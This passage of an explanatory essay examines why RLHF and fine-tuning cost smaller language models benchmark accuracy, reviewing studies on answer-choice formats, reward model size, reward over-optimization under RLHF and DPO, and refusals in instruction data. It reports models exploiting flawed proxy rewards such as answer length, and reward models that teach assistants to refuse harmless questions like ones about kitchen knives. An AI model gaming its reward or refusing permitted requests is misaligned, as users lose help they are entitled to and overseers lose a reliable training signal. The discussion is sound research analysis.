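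The models also started RLHF from different points. In the context distillation before RLHF, every model learned to match the prompted predictions of a 52-billion-parameter model. The largest model was matching its own predictions, while the others were matching those of a different model. Imitating a different model may have made the small models less accurate, or its better predictions may have helped them. Testing each model between distillation and RLHF would show which happened.

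To separate the effect of the feedback's source from that of model size, researchers could collect one set of comparisons between a small model's answers and another between a large model's answers, then train each model on each set. The two explanations predict different results in the middle two rows.

| Model in training | Feedback on answers from | Prediction if the data source matters | Prediction if capacity matters |
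|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Large model | Loss | Loss |
| Small | Small model | Little or no loss | Loss |
| Large | Small model | Loss | Little or no loss |
| Large | Large model | Little or no loss | Little or no loss |

Both sets would need the same number of comparisons, and the reward models would need to be the same size. The experiment would be cheap if a large reward model, rather than people, supplied the preferences.

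The data source probably isn't the whole explanation. Askell and colleagues had already found that a prompt alone, with no feedback, lowered small models' scores on HumanEval and raised large models' scores. Crowdworkers also preferred small models after RLHF to the same models before it, so the reward was still useful for models more than fifty times smaller than the one that wrote the replies. But people can prefer a model's replies even when its exam scores fall.

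Bai and colleagues also trained their larger models for longer, because those runs were more stable. If each step of RLHF does a little damage, the longer training should have hurt the large models most, so it can't explain their better accuracy. It may help explain why large assistants often produce more repetitive output, since Bai and colleagues think the output of their large models narrowed more because of longer training rather than size.

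### Lists of answer choices

Four of the seven benchmarks in the Anthropic average (MMLU, OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets) gave the model a lettered list of options before it answered. Bai and colleagues report that such lists tend to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones, and warn that this makes ability appear to jump at a certain size.

The base model and the assistant are given the same list, so the format can create a difference between them only if RLHF changes how well a model uses the list. Ignoring lucky guesses, a score is roughly the share of questions a model can answer, multiplied by how often it gives those answers in the required form. The figures below are invented.

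| Model | Knows the answer | Gives it in the right form | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 60% | 70% | 42.0% |
| Large assistant | 55% | 90% | 49.5% |
| Small base model | 30% | 70% | 21.0% |
| Small assistant | 25% | 75% | 18.8% |

Both models have forgotten the answers to 5% of the questions. The large one appears to have an alignment bonus because it became much better at following the instructions, while the small one appears to have an alignment tax. With worked examples in the prompt, both models might give known answers in the right form 95% of the time, before and after post-training. The large model's score would then fall from 57% to about 52%, revealing the loss.

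The large Anthropic models' average few-shot scores stayed the same after RLHF, so a hidden loss of this size is unlikely on those benchmarks. RLHF is also only a partial substitute for examples. On TruthfulQA, it closed a little less than half of the gap between scores with no examples and scores with 50.

Lists of options can't explain all of the large models' gains, because their zero-shot accuracy also rose on HellaSwag and Lambada, which have no such lists. The lists may also have hidden some of the damage to small models. A small base model that can't use the list starts near chance, as the smallest BLOOMZ model does, so its accuracy can't fall much further.

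If test format causes the size trend, the trend should shrink when researchers remove the lists or add worked examples. If small models lose knowledge because they lack capacity, they should still score below their own base models on those tests.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models more easily learned to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons and varied the share about harmlessness from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, so the two standards often favour opposite replies. Larger reward models handled uneven mixtures better. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at distinguishing harmful requests from reasonable ones, and so at applying the right standard to each.

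The weighting test described earlier fits this, since extra weight on harmlessness reduced accuracy on helpfulness much less in the largest reward model than in the smallest (1.5% against 7.4%). But a reward model's lower accuracy at picking the more helpful reply is not a loss of knowledge, and it doesn't show whether an assistant has lost any. A reward model's mistakes can still affect the assistant through training. If a reward model misclassifies a question about kitchen knives as a threat, it will reward a refusal, and the assistant will learn to refuse such questions.

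A large reward model didn't prevent this problem. Early in the project, Bai and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter assistant with a reward model of the same size. The assistant's harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range in the feedback data, while its helpfulness scores probably still had room to rise. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the harmlessness feedback, from which the model learned what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like.

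If conflicting goals cause the alignment tax in small models, training them for helpfulness alone should reduce it. We would have no reason to expect this reduction if the cause were limited capacity and the amount of training stayed the same.

### Too much optimization of an imperfect reward

A reward model only approximates what people want. As training raises the scores it gives, the true quality of the answers usually rises at first, then levels off and falls, a pattern researchers call over-optimization. For example, if longer answers in the feedback tended to be better, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

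Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for people. Its score counted as the true, or "gold", reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those labels. The team then trained GPT-3 models to raise the proxy score, with no KL penalty in the main runs. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, the gold reward in reinforcement learning closely followed

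$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where α and β are fitted constants. (This β has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

In the fits, α hardly depended on the size of the proxy reward model, but β was lower for larger proxies. Developers can therefore train for longer with a larger reward model before quality declines. For example, if α is 1 and a larger proxy lowers β from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak gold reward rises from 1.8 to 3.1, and the KL divergence at which it occurs rises from about 20 to about 106.

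The size of the model being trained mattered much less. Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. They saw similar results with a much larger proxy. These results show little sign of a trend with model size, though two sizes are too few to rule one out.

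The 6-billion-parameter model moved less than the smaller model in the same number of steps, so it may be less over-optimized if a developer trains both for equally long. This is some evidence that larger models don't need to move as far, although the two models were not compared at equal reward.

The amount of feedback sets a limit as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the gain in true reward can't exceed

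$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, and $p$ is the share of those answers relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise the limit. If $p$ is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 6.4, and ten times as many support only about 8.7.

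The size of the model being trained doesn't appear directly in this limit. Aouad and colleagues found that the square root of $\log M$ fitted their experiments well, but they used answers from a single 4-billion-parameter model, so they didn't test whether its size matters. The figures also don't apply directly to RLHF, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than picking the best of several answers.

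### Why size seemed to matter under DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a much stronger effect of size in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models from the open Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained each size with seven strengths of the KL constraint and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

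At the same settings, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones, and its summaries began to worsen almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to over-optimization and showed little or none with IPO.

This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, but DPO has no separate reward model. The network being trained supplies an implicit reward, β times the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become since the start of training. A larger model under DPO is thus also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are harder to exploit. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the size of the reward model.

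The models' use of length fits this reading. Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length alone predicted its implicit reward much better in the smallest model than in the two larger ones. The smallest model seems to have learned a cruder standard for a good summary. But it also moved further, and the experiment can't separate the effects of a cruder standard from those of moving too far.

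Larger models may also be better at exploiting a flawed reward. Canale cites earlier work in which more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. Over-optimization could therefore get worse as the assistant grows if the reward model stays the same.

### The size of the reward model in RLHF

Anthropic's experiments on the robustness of RLHF trained assistants of seven sizes, either all against a 52-billion-parameter reward model or each against a reward model of its own size. Bai and colleagues report that training against the smaller reward models eventually led to poor results, as scored by a separate 52-billion-parameter reward model. These scores may have been biased towards assistants trained against a similar reward model, although the two 52-billion-parameter models were trained on different halves of the feedback.

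Reward model size can explain the losses in benchmark accuracy only if the small assistants in that comparison were trained with small reward models. If all the assistants were trained with a 52-billion-parameter reward model, its size can't explain any difference between them, though it may still have scored the small assistants' replies poorly because they were unlike those it was trained on.

By contrast, OpenAI trained no reward model larger than 6 billion parameters for InstructGPT, according to Bai and colleagues, so the 175-billion-parameter assistant learned from a much smaller reward model. It also had the largest losses under plain RLHF. This is what one might expect if a large reward model protects against losses, and the opposite of what one would expect if the assistant's own capacity does. The limited tuning of the largest model could also explain its losses.

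A direct test would train a small assistant with a large reward model and a large assistant with a small one, then measure both on the same benchmarks. The benchmarks are essential because Gao and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues measured gold reward and summary quality, not lost ability. A model that has learned to write bloated summaries may still answer exam questions as well as before, so over-optimization is a proven cause of worse answers but only a possible cause of the alignment tax.

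### Refusals in the instruction data

Supervised fine-tuning can also reward unhelpful answers if many of the example answers are refusals. In *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on a public instruction dataset and conversations from their chat app. They then removed refusals and similar "aligned" answers, about a third of the data, and trained the base model again on the rest.

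| Test | Base model | Trained with refusals | Trained without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 |
| HumanEval | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 |
| DROP | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 |

Removing the refusals raised every score. On DROP, it eliminated about 60% of the loss from fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned model still scored below its base model on DROP and HumanEval, so refusals can't be the only cause. The paper's most striking figure, a 33% improvement on HumanEval, amounts to only five more problems solved out of 164.

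A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the second model trained on about a third less data, because Bekbayev and colleagues didn't replace the answers they removed. They had noticed that more than one pass through the data made their models worse, so less training might have helped by itself. A simple control would have been to train another model after removing a random third of the conversations. It is also unclear whether the first model lost the ability to answer or merely learned to refuse. Counting the refusals in its test answers would help distinguish the two.

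If refusals are responsible, replacing them with the same number of informative answers should reduce the degradation at every model size. Limited capacity alone wouldn't explain this improvement, because the model would still be learning the same number of examples. Bekbayev and colleagues report results at only one size, so they can't show whether refusals harm small models more.

Refusals might harm small models more if those models can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones and so refuse too often. Bai and colleagues have some evidence on this. They scored each prompt by how unusual the model's internal activations were compared with those for ordinary requests for help. In the largest model, an attempt to provoke harm had about an 85% chance of scoring as more unusual than an ordinary request, and smaller models separated the two less well. But with ten harmful examples, the 13-million-parameter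 model reached 86%, while the largest reached 94%. Even a very small model therefore contains much of the information it needs to refuse selectively, and a few well-chosen examples may make that information usable.
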